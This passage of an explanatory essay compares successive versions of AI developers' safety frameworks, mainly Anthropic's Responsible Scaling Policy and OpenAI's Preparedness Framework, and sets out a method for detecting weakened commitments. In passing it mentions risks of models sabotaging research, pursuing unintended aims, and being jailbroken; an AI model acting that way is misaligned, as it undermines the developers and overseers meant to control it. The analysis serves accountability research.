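# How AI Developers' Published Safety Commitments Have Been Weakened, 2023–2026, and How to Draft Them So That It Shows

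## What AI developers have promised and where it is written

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

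AI developers publish their safety commitments in documents with different names, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. These documents began as voluntary texts. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on them, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, but the developers still write them and can change them.

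### How a framework works

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises safeguards that depend on what its models can do. The developer starts with threat models, which are plausible paths from an AI model to a catastrophe. For each path, it identifies the ability a model would need and states it in words or numbers as a capability threshold. It then tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add a safeguard, such as filters on the model's answers, monitoring of users, or tighter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). If the safeguard is not ready, the developer holds the model back.

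OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is a fairly simple example. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, someone with basic technical training, who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A higher level, Critical, covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. At that level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

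Someone has to judge whether "sufficiently" has been reached. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses this and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The developer therefore sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the result.

Other companies fill in the same outline differently. Google DeepMind sets thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios, all in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)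 described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is structured differently. It contains a table with three columns: capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Much of the detail is in two other documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's assessment of the overall risk from its models.

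METR split the twelve frameworks into nine elements and counted how many companies had each. All twelve had some safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and some provision for updating the text. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine said when or how often the company would run its tests, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven addressed elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability so that a test doesn't underestimate it. Provisions for updating the text are therefore more common than conditions for halting release or development. The counts record only whether an element is present, not how firmly the company commits to it. METR counts xAI as having thresholds, for example, although xAI's document describes thresholds and procedures that it "may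 utilize".

### The two joint pledges

Two sets of promises each cover several companies. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks with one another and governments, to protect unreleased weights, and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

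The White House text has no thresholds and no stopping point. A company could test a model, find something alarming, report it, release the model anyway and still fairly claim to have kept its word. The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful than the best then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Each of the twenty promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents,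 lists frameworks from twelve of them.

The signatories also agreed on what a framework had to contain. It should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how the company would stay below them, and state what the company would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories further promised internal accountability, public transparency (except for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details), and an explanation of how outsiders are involved in the process. The Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds, so nearly everything a checker can test is in the individual frameworks.

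### The texts by date

The table lists the joint pledges and the successive versions of five developers' frameworks. The dates and descriptions for Anthropic come from the changelog at the end of its current policy. The table covers Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI up to December 2025, the date of METR's comparison.

| Date | Text | Developer or signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | 7 companies, later 16 | Testing, security, reporting; no thresholds |
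| Sept 19, 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | Anthropic | First framework; capability levels tied to safeguards and a pause |
| Dec 18, 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | OpenAI | First version |
| May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Google DeepMind | Introduces Critical Capability Levels |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies, later 20 | Promise to publish a framework with thresholds |
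| Oct 15, 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | Anthropic | Separates thresholds from required safeguards; less prescriptive testing rules |
| Feb 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Google DeepMind | Adds recommended security levels |
| Feb 2025 | Frontier AI Framework | Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological threat scenarios |
| Feb 2025 | Risk Management Framework (draft) | xAI | Draft for later revision |
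| Mar 31, 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | Anthropic | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| Apr 15, 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI | Two levels, High and Critical |
| May 14, 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Anthropic | Changes which insiders one security standard covers |
| Aug 2025 | Risk Management Framework | xAI | Replaces the draft |
| Sept 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Google DeepMind | Covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment |
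| Feb 24, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Anthropic | Complete rewrite; adds Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| Apr 2, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | Anthropic | Rewords the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| Apr 29, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | Anthropic | More powers for its Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review |
| May 26, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | Anthropic | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
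| July 8, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Anthropic | Revises the AI research threshold; changes the scope and sharing of Risk Reports |

Version 3.4, the July text, still seems to be Anthropic's latest. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treated it as current on November 6.

OpenAI's position is less settled. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement of it. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and added that the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". No replacement was among the newest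 entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page on November 10. The 2025 text is therefore probably the one to start from when checking OpenAI's conduct in late 2026, though a successor may replace it.

These companies also make promises outside their frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that its internal practices went beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic edits its Roadmap on a different schedule from its policy and moves completed or meaningfully modified goals to an archive (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). Some commitments begin in essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief executive that the company has committed to working with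 embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's, and describes further voluntary steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Such promises can be sincere but lack a version number, changelog or amendment procedure.

### Why developers keep the right to amend

Developers say openly that these texts will change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called itself "a living document", and OpenAI repeated the phrase in 2025. Anthropic writes that it always intended its policy to be a living document.

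The main reason developers give is that the science of testing is young. To stop well short of a dangerous ability, a developer needs to know how far its model is from the threshold and how much closer the next round of training will bring it. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by setting a sixfold buffer between its current models and a capability threshold. In the notes to version 2.0, Anthropic explained that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict confidently how large such a buffer should be. It also reported that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Microsoft gives a similar reason for describing its thresholds in words instead of numbers, which is that understanding of the field is "nascent and evolving".

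This argument is sound but limited. A developer that froze its 2023 tests would by now be measuring very little. Revision can also make a policy stricter, as when Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board, the power to demand outside review of a Risk Report. But uncertainty about how to measure a danger is mostly a reason to change the measurements. It is a much weaker reason to change how much danger a company will accept, or to change a promise to stop. Anthropic also concedes that flexible wording has a drawback, because one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

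A company that makes a promise can also amend it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect and log the differences. Nobody outside the company's own governance can refuse the change. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He grants that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

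### Four ways a promise can fail

If a developer can rewrite its own promise, the promise may fail without anyone breaking it. Suppose a developer's framework says, "Before each release, an outside laboratory will test the model for help with biological weapons, and we will publish the results within 30 days of release." This promise could fail in four ways.

- Open breach is conduct that contradicts the text in force on any reasonable reading: the company releases a model that no outside laboratory has tested.
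- Weakening by revision is a change to the text so that it demands less: a month before the release, the company replaces "will test" with "may test".
- Reinterpretation leaves the text alone and reads it so that it demands less: the company gives an untested model to two million paying customers and calls this a preview, not a release.
- Lapse means letting a promised date or report pass without delivery: the laboratory does its test, the thirty days run out, and the company publishes nothing.

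The categories overlap somewhat. A lapse also contradicts the text, so a strict reader could count it as an open breach. It has a separate name because it is so easy to miss. No new document or announcement marks a lapse, so the only way to catch one is to have written down the date beforehand.

The difference between reinterpreting a commitment and openly breaching it depends on what counts as a "reasonable" reading. Most people would not accept that a model available to two million customers is only a preview, but they might if it were available to two hundred. If the framework never defines "release", the company has a lot of room to argue. To catch reinterpretation, a checker has to compare the framework with the system card, the report on tests and safeguards published with a model, and see how the company applied each term.

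Weakening by revision differs from the other failures because the company may comply throughout, first with the old text and then with the new one. The change is visible only when the two versions are compared. Calling a revision a weakening doesn't imply a bad motive, since a company can have an excellent reason for it, such as finding that the old test measured the wrong thing. The failures can also combine. A company might read a term loosely for one release and then write that reading into the next version of the text, so that conduct that once needed a generous interpretation now plainly complies.

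## Breaking a commitment into parts and comparing versions

A weakening by revision shows only when someone compares two versions, so a checker starts by saving a dated copy of the text in force. Developers don't always promise to keep old versions online. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep the current policy and past Roadmaps on its website. It also posts its earlier policies, back to 2023, but doesn't promise in the policy to keep doing so. Saving OpenAI's framework is more urgent because the company has been rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

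The copy should be the original file, including footnotes and tables. Outside archives are a useful backup if a company takes a document down, but they can be incomplete. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an unofficial plain-text copy of the 2023 text, carries a warning that it may lack footnotes and tables. Footnotes and tables matter because OpenAI sets its thresholds in tables and Anthropic made one of its most disputed changes in a footnote.

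### The nine parts of a promise

The checker then splits each promise into nine parts:

- who acts
- what triggers the action
- how anyone can measure whether the company has kept the promise
- what the action is
- how strong the verb is
- when the action is due
- what exceptions apply
- who decides
- how the company may amend the promise

An empty part is already a finding. A company can't miss a date that it never set.

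OpenAI's promise about outside testing is a good one to practise on. The left-hand column below gives the wording OpenAI published in December 2023, and the right-hand column comes from its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025).

| Part | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "Qualified, independent third-parties" | OpenAI, working with third parties |
| Trigger | None; the promise covers the tests in general | OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing |
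| Measurement | Auditors reproduce the findings or review the methods | Not stated |
| Action | Audit of OpenAI's tests and safeguards | Independent evaluation of the model |
| Verb | "will" | "will" |
| Date | At intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group, or on request | None |
| Exceptions | None in the clause | Applies only "when available and feasible" |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group, leadership or the board | OpenAI |
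| Amendment | The Group reviews a written case with evidence for and against; leadership decides | The Group makes a recommendation; leadership decides |

The verb is the same in both columns, so a search for softened verbs would miss the weakening, which is in the trigger and the exceptions. In the 2023 version, outside auditors would check OpenAI's tests routinely, while in the 2025 version they do so only if OpenAI thinks a release needs it and they are available. The verb does weaken in a separate clause on outside tests of safeguards, which says OpenAI "may seek this out in particular" for models above its High threshold, the models that most need those tests.

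The old promise was also less firm than it looks. The Safety Advisory Group could have set any interval, however long. On the page after the promise, the 2023 document gives two worked scenarios in which OpenAI has an outside audit done, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". So a version of the 2025 exception existed from the start, but outside the promise itself, which is why a checker filling in the "exceptions" row has to search the whole document.

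Triggers deserve the same care as exceptions, because a company can make a firm promise that applies only under a vague condition. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, but Google decides what "meaningful" and "material" mean. The trigger for Meta's strictest rules similarly depends on one word, since a model has to "uniquely" enable a threat scenario before they apply.

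### A scale of verbs

Verbs still matter, and the simplest way to rank them is to ask what evidence would prove a breach.

| Verb | Example | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| will | Anthropic "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Six months pass without a report |
| aim to | Anthropic will "aim to minimize redactions" in the public version | Evidence that it was not trying to |
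| expect to | Anthropic expects to "continuously meet" its industry-wide criteria on known biological and chemical weapons | Evidence that it did not expect to when it wrote this |
| strive to | Anthropic will "strive to avoid" lowering a Roadmap goal just because it cannot reach it | Evidence that it made no effort |
| may | OpenAI "may seek" outside tests of its safeguards | Nothing |

The order of the middle three is debatable, since "strive" suggests more effort than "aim", and "expect" is really a forecast. The differences matter little to an outsider, because proving a breach of any of the three means proving what people inside the company intended. The biggest weakening is from "will" to whichever verb comes next.

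"Will" often precedes a weaker verb, as in "we will strive to", and in that case the weaker verb is the one to record. An adverb can also weaken a commitment. Anthropic's first policy said that the company "will conduct an evaluation" at fixed points, while version 2.0 said it would do so "routinely". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two versions, calls that word problematic and asks for a plain commitment to a maximum interval. Nouns can change too. GovAI points out that version 3.0 turned some of what Anthropic had promised to do on its own into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will "strive to advance".

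Sometimes the main verb stays the same but the limit on it changes. In both versions of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group "will strive to recommend" measures that disrupt the company as little as possible. In 2023 OpenAI added the limit "while not compromising safety", which it replaced in 2025 with "while still mitigating risks of severe harm". Almost any safeguard mitigates a risk to some extent, so the second limit is easier to satisfy.

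Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) use a more formal scale in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. It comes from affordance theory, the study of what an object lets a particular person do, such as whether a barrier only discourages walkers or stops them. The scale runs from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand", with "discourage" and "refuse" for the negative cases. They used it to grade clauses of OpenAI's 2025 framework for their effect on the company's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

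The researchers found no clause that "demands" anything. The framework "requests" tests for some risks and board oversight of leadership's decisions, while it "allows" leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. They placed only one clause at the strong end of the scale, and it protects leadership. In it, OpenAI writes that leadership can decide without the Group, which has no ability to "filibuster", and the researchers graded this as a refusal to let the Group block a decision.

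The finding about who decides is solid, and anyone can confirm it from the text. The broad conclusion that the framework guarantees nothing is weaker. One reason Coggins and colleagues give is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could require anything, and the grade would no longer distinguish firm wording from soft wording. OpenAI does write that "every covered model undergoes" its automated tests before deployment, which belongs near the top of a scale of firmness.

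*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reaches a similar verdict on narrower grounds. It argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. Of the nine parts, the measurement is missing. The review also credits the 2025 text with a more sensible structure and new attention to misaligned models used inside the company. A comparison should record what got stricter as well.

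Grading a single version also can't show whether anything has changed. The "filibuster" sentence was already in the 2023 framework. The researchers count OpenAI's removal of the "medium" risk level as encouragement to release models at that level, but the 2023 text let OpenAI release them too. Both may well be weaknesses, but they didn't make the framework weaker than it was in 2023.

### Three revisions at Anthropic

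Anthropic gives reasons for most changes to its policy in a changelog at the end of the document, so the changelog is useful for comparing versions. Three entries cover changes to tests and security between October 2024 and May 2025.

Version 2.0 replaced prespecified tests and pass marks with what Anthropic calls an affirmative case, an argument from evidence that a model is far enough from a capability threshold. Anthropic explains that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" or may be stricter than the danger warrants. The new rule demands more in one respect, because Anthropic would still have to make its case for a model that passed every listed test. But outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published pass mark. They can only judge Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic decides whether that argument is good enough.

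The old tests may have been less fixed than Anthropic's word "prespecified" suggests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes conflicting evidence on this. The first policy listed five tasks for measuring a model's ability to act on its own, but called them "placeholders" that would "almost certainly change substantially". On one reading, the real threshold was a success rate above 50% on tasks of that general kind, whatever the particular tasks. But a later Anthropic report gave the threshold as 50% on "a suite of five tasks". This ambiguity is a reason to compare the texts themselves and not only the company's description of them.

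Along with version 2.0, Anthropic (2026) posted a list of four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. One round of tests finished three days late. The company had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although on one reading it should have updated it. Some tests had left out basic methods of getting a model's best performance, such as giving it several attempts and counting the best. The tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal and concluded that it needed "more flexibility" and better tracking of its own compliance.

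Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this list. In three of the four cases it describes (the late tests, the changed tasks and the buffer), version 2.0 relaxed or removed the rule Anthropic had fallen short of. This suggests that it is useful to compare a company's known shortfalls with the clauses it then rewrites, though it doesn't show that the rules were good.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". Under that commitment, the company would never work at one AI Safety Level (ASL) without having written down the next, including "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model approaching it. Anthropic's reason for dropping the commitment was that it "would add unnecessary complexity", since dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all of its capability thresholds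 whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

The verb in the new promise is just as firm, but the action is different. Defining a set of tests produces something that an outsider can ask to see, while reconsidering a list may leave no trace. The difference came up within two months, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds were high-level, and the policy did not contain the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise had covered.

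Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before that release. It narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, the rules for protecting a model's weights from theft. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones. On its website, Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

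Anthropic's reasons depend on how it expects harm to happen. In the weapons scenario behind ASL-3, many people get access to an unguarded model, and Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's safeguards for any request) is more likely to cause this than theft. It adds that only a "relatively small number of employees" could steal a model. For the scenario in which AI automates AI research, it says the danger is mostly sabotage by the model, which doesn't require theft.

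Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this at the time. The excluded group included any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic didn't explain this phrase, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it meant a handful of people or much of the technical staff. Anthropic still promised to stop outside criminals, but criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so that promise is harder to rely on if the exclusion covers many accounts. Greenblatt also thought a model able to speed up AI research would be well worth stealing.

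Greenblatt also objected to the timing, because changing the security standard a week before it first applied to a release suggests that the company's security might not have met the old version. Greenblatt granted that Anthropic could have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures, and credited the company with publishing the change in marked-up form. Most of this disagreement is about the size of the excluded group. Anthropic could settle that part by publishing the figure, but until it does, outsiders can't check whether the change was "minor".

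### What "not hard commitments" covers

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic left the section on it unchanged through version 3.4. The section makes firm promises about procedure. Anthropic says that it "will maintain" a Roadmap, will report whether it achieves the goals, and will cover missed and changed goals in its Risk Reports. The softer label applies only to reaching the goals, so a company that missed every goal and reported this candidly would have kept its word.

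The policy's main table makes it easy to misread how strong a goal is. In the row on automated research, Anthropic writes "We will" before a list that includes completing "moonshot" security projects and logging all critical AI-development work. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents, and adds no "separate or additional plans". Many of the items are Roadmap goals. GovAI reads the row as a commitment to pursue those goals, which seems right, and pursuing a goal is closer to "aim to" than to "will". When a table summarises other passages, a checker has to trace each item to the passage where the company made the promise and use the verb from that passage.

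The goals have little legal weight either. Anthropic describes the whole policy as voluntary and says it uses separate documents for legal requirements that go further than the policy or differ from it. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law on frontier AI, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If Gallagher is right, missing a Roadmap goal breaks neither the policy nor the framework.

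The Roadmap still has some value, because public grading puts some pressure on a company. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, and it replaced one of them, launching the moonshot projects, with more detailed goals for those projects. But an if-then commitment creates a different kind of pressure, because a missing safeguard holds up a release.

### What changelogs and redlines miss

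A redline is a copy of a new version with every change from the old one marked. It is the best aid for comparing versions because the company can't choose which changes to mention. As of its May 2026 update, Anthropic's page of versions listed redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Anthropic therefore provided redlines mostly for smaller revisions, and not for the versions that replaced the tests, dropped the promise about the next level and narrowed the pause commitment.

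The lack of a redline for 3.0 has a fair excuse, since 3.0 was a complete rewrite and a redline would show a page of crossed-out text followed by a page of new text. But the changelog entry is no substitute, because it is two sentences long and the second is a link to an explanation elsewhere. In a case like this, the checker should list each promise in the old version and look for what became of it in the new one, because reading the new version alone won't show what was removed.

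A company decides which changes its changelog mentions, and it may keep more than one changelog. The changelog inside Anthropic's policy states that version 2.1 dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests. The summary of 2.1 on Anthropic's website describes "minor updates" and mentions the new promise to reconsider thresholds, but not the old promise it replaced. Obsolete had to amend its article to make clear that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a redline linked from the same page, where fewer people would look.

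Even a detailed change log can omit small changes that only a line-by-line comparison reveals. In version 3.0, Anthropic said that a Risk Report would cover an internal model if it posed significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". Version 3.4 instead compares the internal model with those "covered by a prior Risk Report". The log for 3.4 explains another change to the scope of these reports, a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, but no entry since 3.0 describes the new comparison. The change could narrow or widen what the reports cover. If an earlier report already covered a very dangerous internal model, Anthropic can now leave a similar one out of the next report. If Anthropic has released stronger public models since the last report, an internal model meets the new test more easily than the old one. The effect is probably small.

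Elsewhere in the same log, the company openly states that fully unredacted Risk Reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It explains that some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

OpenAI attached a change log of twelve items to its 2025 framework, but the log does not include the weaker promise on outside audits. The table lists five more changes found by comparing the two texts.

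| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially trained test versions | OpenAI will test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse | Fine-tuning appears only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Only as "more detail" on how it tests |
| Safety drills | The Safety Advisory Group will call for them, with a recommended minimum of one a year | None | Yes |
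| Information for the board | The board receives documentation without having to ask | A board committee can require reports | No |
| Information for staff | Reports and decisions are visible inside the company, with redactions | Employees may request a summary | No |
| Changes to the framework | A proposal includes the evidence for and against | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal | No |

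The change log lists only the safety drills as something OpenAI was giving up. The nearest entry to the changes affecting the board and staff is OpenAI's promise to "clarify the governance process", so a reader of the log would have learned of one or two of these changes. OpenAI's announcement of the new framework mentioned none of them and described the framework as having "stronger requirements" for what counts as minimising a risk.

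Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, nonetheless noticed that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are finished models given extra training for a narrow purpose. Extra training in virology, for example, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025), though he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated.

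OpenAI has a partial answer in its 2025 text, which calls for tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and treats letting customers fine-tune the model as a change that can require a new assessment. If an attacker can only use the model through OpenAI's products and can't fine-tune it, testing a fine-tuned version may overstate the danger. But someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model freely, and the 2023 promise covered that case without requiring anyone to predict the theft.

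### Independent trackers

Few people have time to read every version of every framework, so outside trackers can help. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher sorts its cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them, which correspond roughly to reinterpretation, open breach and weakening by revision. Gallagher has no separate category for lapses but describes one by xAI, which published its full framework six months after the deadline it had accepted. The project also questions the companies and publishes their replies, which a comparison of texts can't provide.

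AI Lab Watch, a site Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, scored companies on their safety practices. A scorecard like that is better for comparing companies with each other than for comparing one company's promises over time. METR's index of frameworks is more useful for tracking changes over time because it links directly to the documents, although it doesn't evaluate them.

Trackers are most reliable for flagging that a commitment may have changed. Watchtower's categories are judgements, and some are open to dispute. For instance, Gallagher files one OpenAI release under "evading the rules", though OpenAI argued that its own wording was ambiguous. A checker who gets an alert from a tracker should still take the two dated copies, fill in the nine parts for each, and see which parts changed.

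## Checking whether a danger threshold has moved

A developer can weaken an if-then commitment by changing the ability that triggers the safeguard, even if the safeguard itself stays the same. This is harder to spot than a softened verb because new definitions of a dangerous ability tend to be longer and more exact than the ones they replace, so they look stricter even when they aren't. The most useful check is to describe what a hypothetical model can do, then compare whether each version of the commitment would have required the developer to act.

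Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is a good one to track because the company has changed it in five of the eight revisions to its policy. It is also unusually important. Anthropic warns that if AI speeds up AI research enough, all the other threats in the policy could "develop very quickly".

### Six wordings in three years

In 2023 Anthropic had no threshold specifically for research. The closest one in version 1.0 was for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. Anthropic tested for this ability with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the threshold, it automatically needed stricter safeguards.

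In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but no longer had to have those safeguards in place. Anthropic said that it had picked the trigger while still working out what the threat was, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly advance AI development".

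Version 2.1 split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvement in algorithms.

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the level for entry-level researchers and went back to a single threshold, for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 Anthropic said that it meant overall progress. Anthropic wrote on its website that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but wrote in the policy's own changelog that the rewording "involves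 some substantive changes".

Version 3.4 contains the current wording. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Overall AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI was helping much. Anthropic can either observe this or expect it.
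- It is plausible that research automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Anthropic also settled a question that had come up in discussion. If AI is making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but something else is holding progress back so that the overall rate is constant or slowing, Anthropic says this does not count.

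| Version | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Sept 2023) | Autonomous replication | Apply stricter safeguards |
| 2.0 (Oct 2024) | Significantly advancing AI development; autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | At the threshold, upgrade safeguards; at the checkpoint, test more and prepare faster |
| 2.1 (Mar 2025) | Automating an entry-level researcher; at a higher level, dramatic acceleration | At the lower level, show in writing how it has dealt with misalignment risks; at the higher level, go beyond ASL-3 safeguards |
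| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Broadly as in 3.4 |
| 3.1 (Apr 2026) | The same, explicitly measured by overall capabilities | Broadly as in 3.4 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling overall progress under three conditions | Get an outside review if the Risk Report is heavily redacted; delay only in some competitive situations |

The duties that follow from crossing the threshold have changed as much as the threshold itself. Under version 2.1, once a model could do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explain in a report how it had reduced them. The company began writing these reports before it had to. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

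Under version 3.4, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then get at least one full outside review of a Risk Report covering that model, but only if the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. It must delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. The more demanding measures, such as protecting weights against well-resourced attackers, are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic must still discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

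### One invented laboratory under six versions

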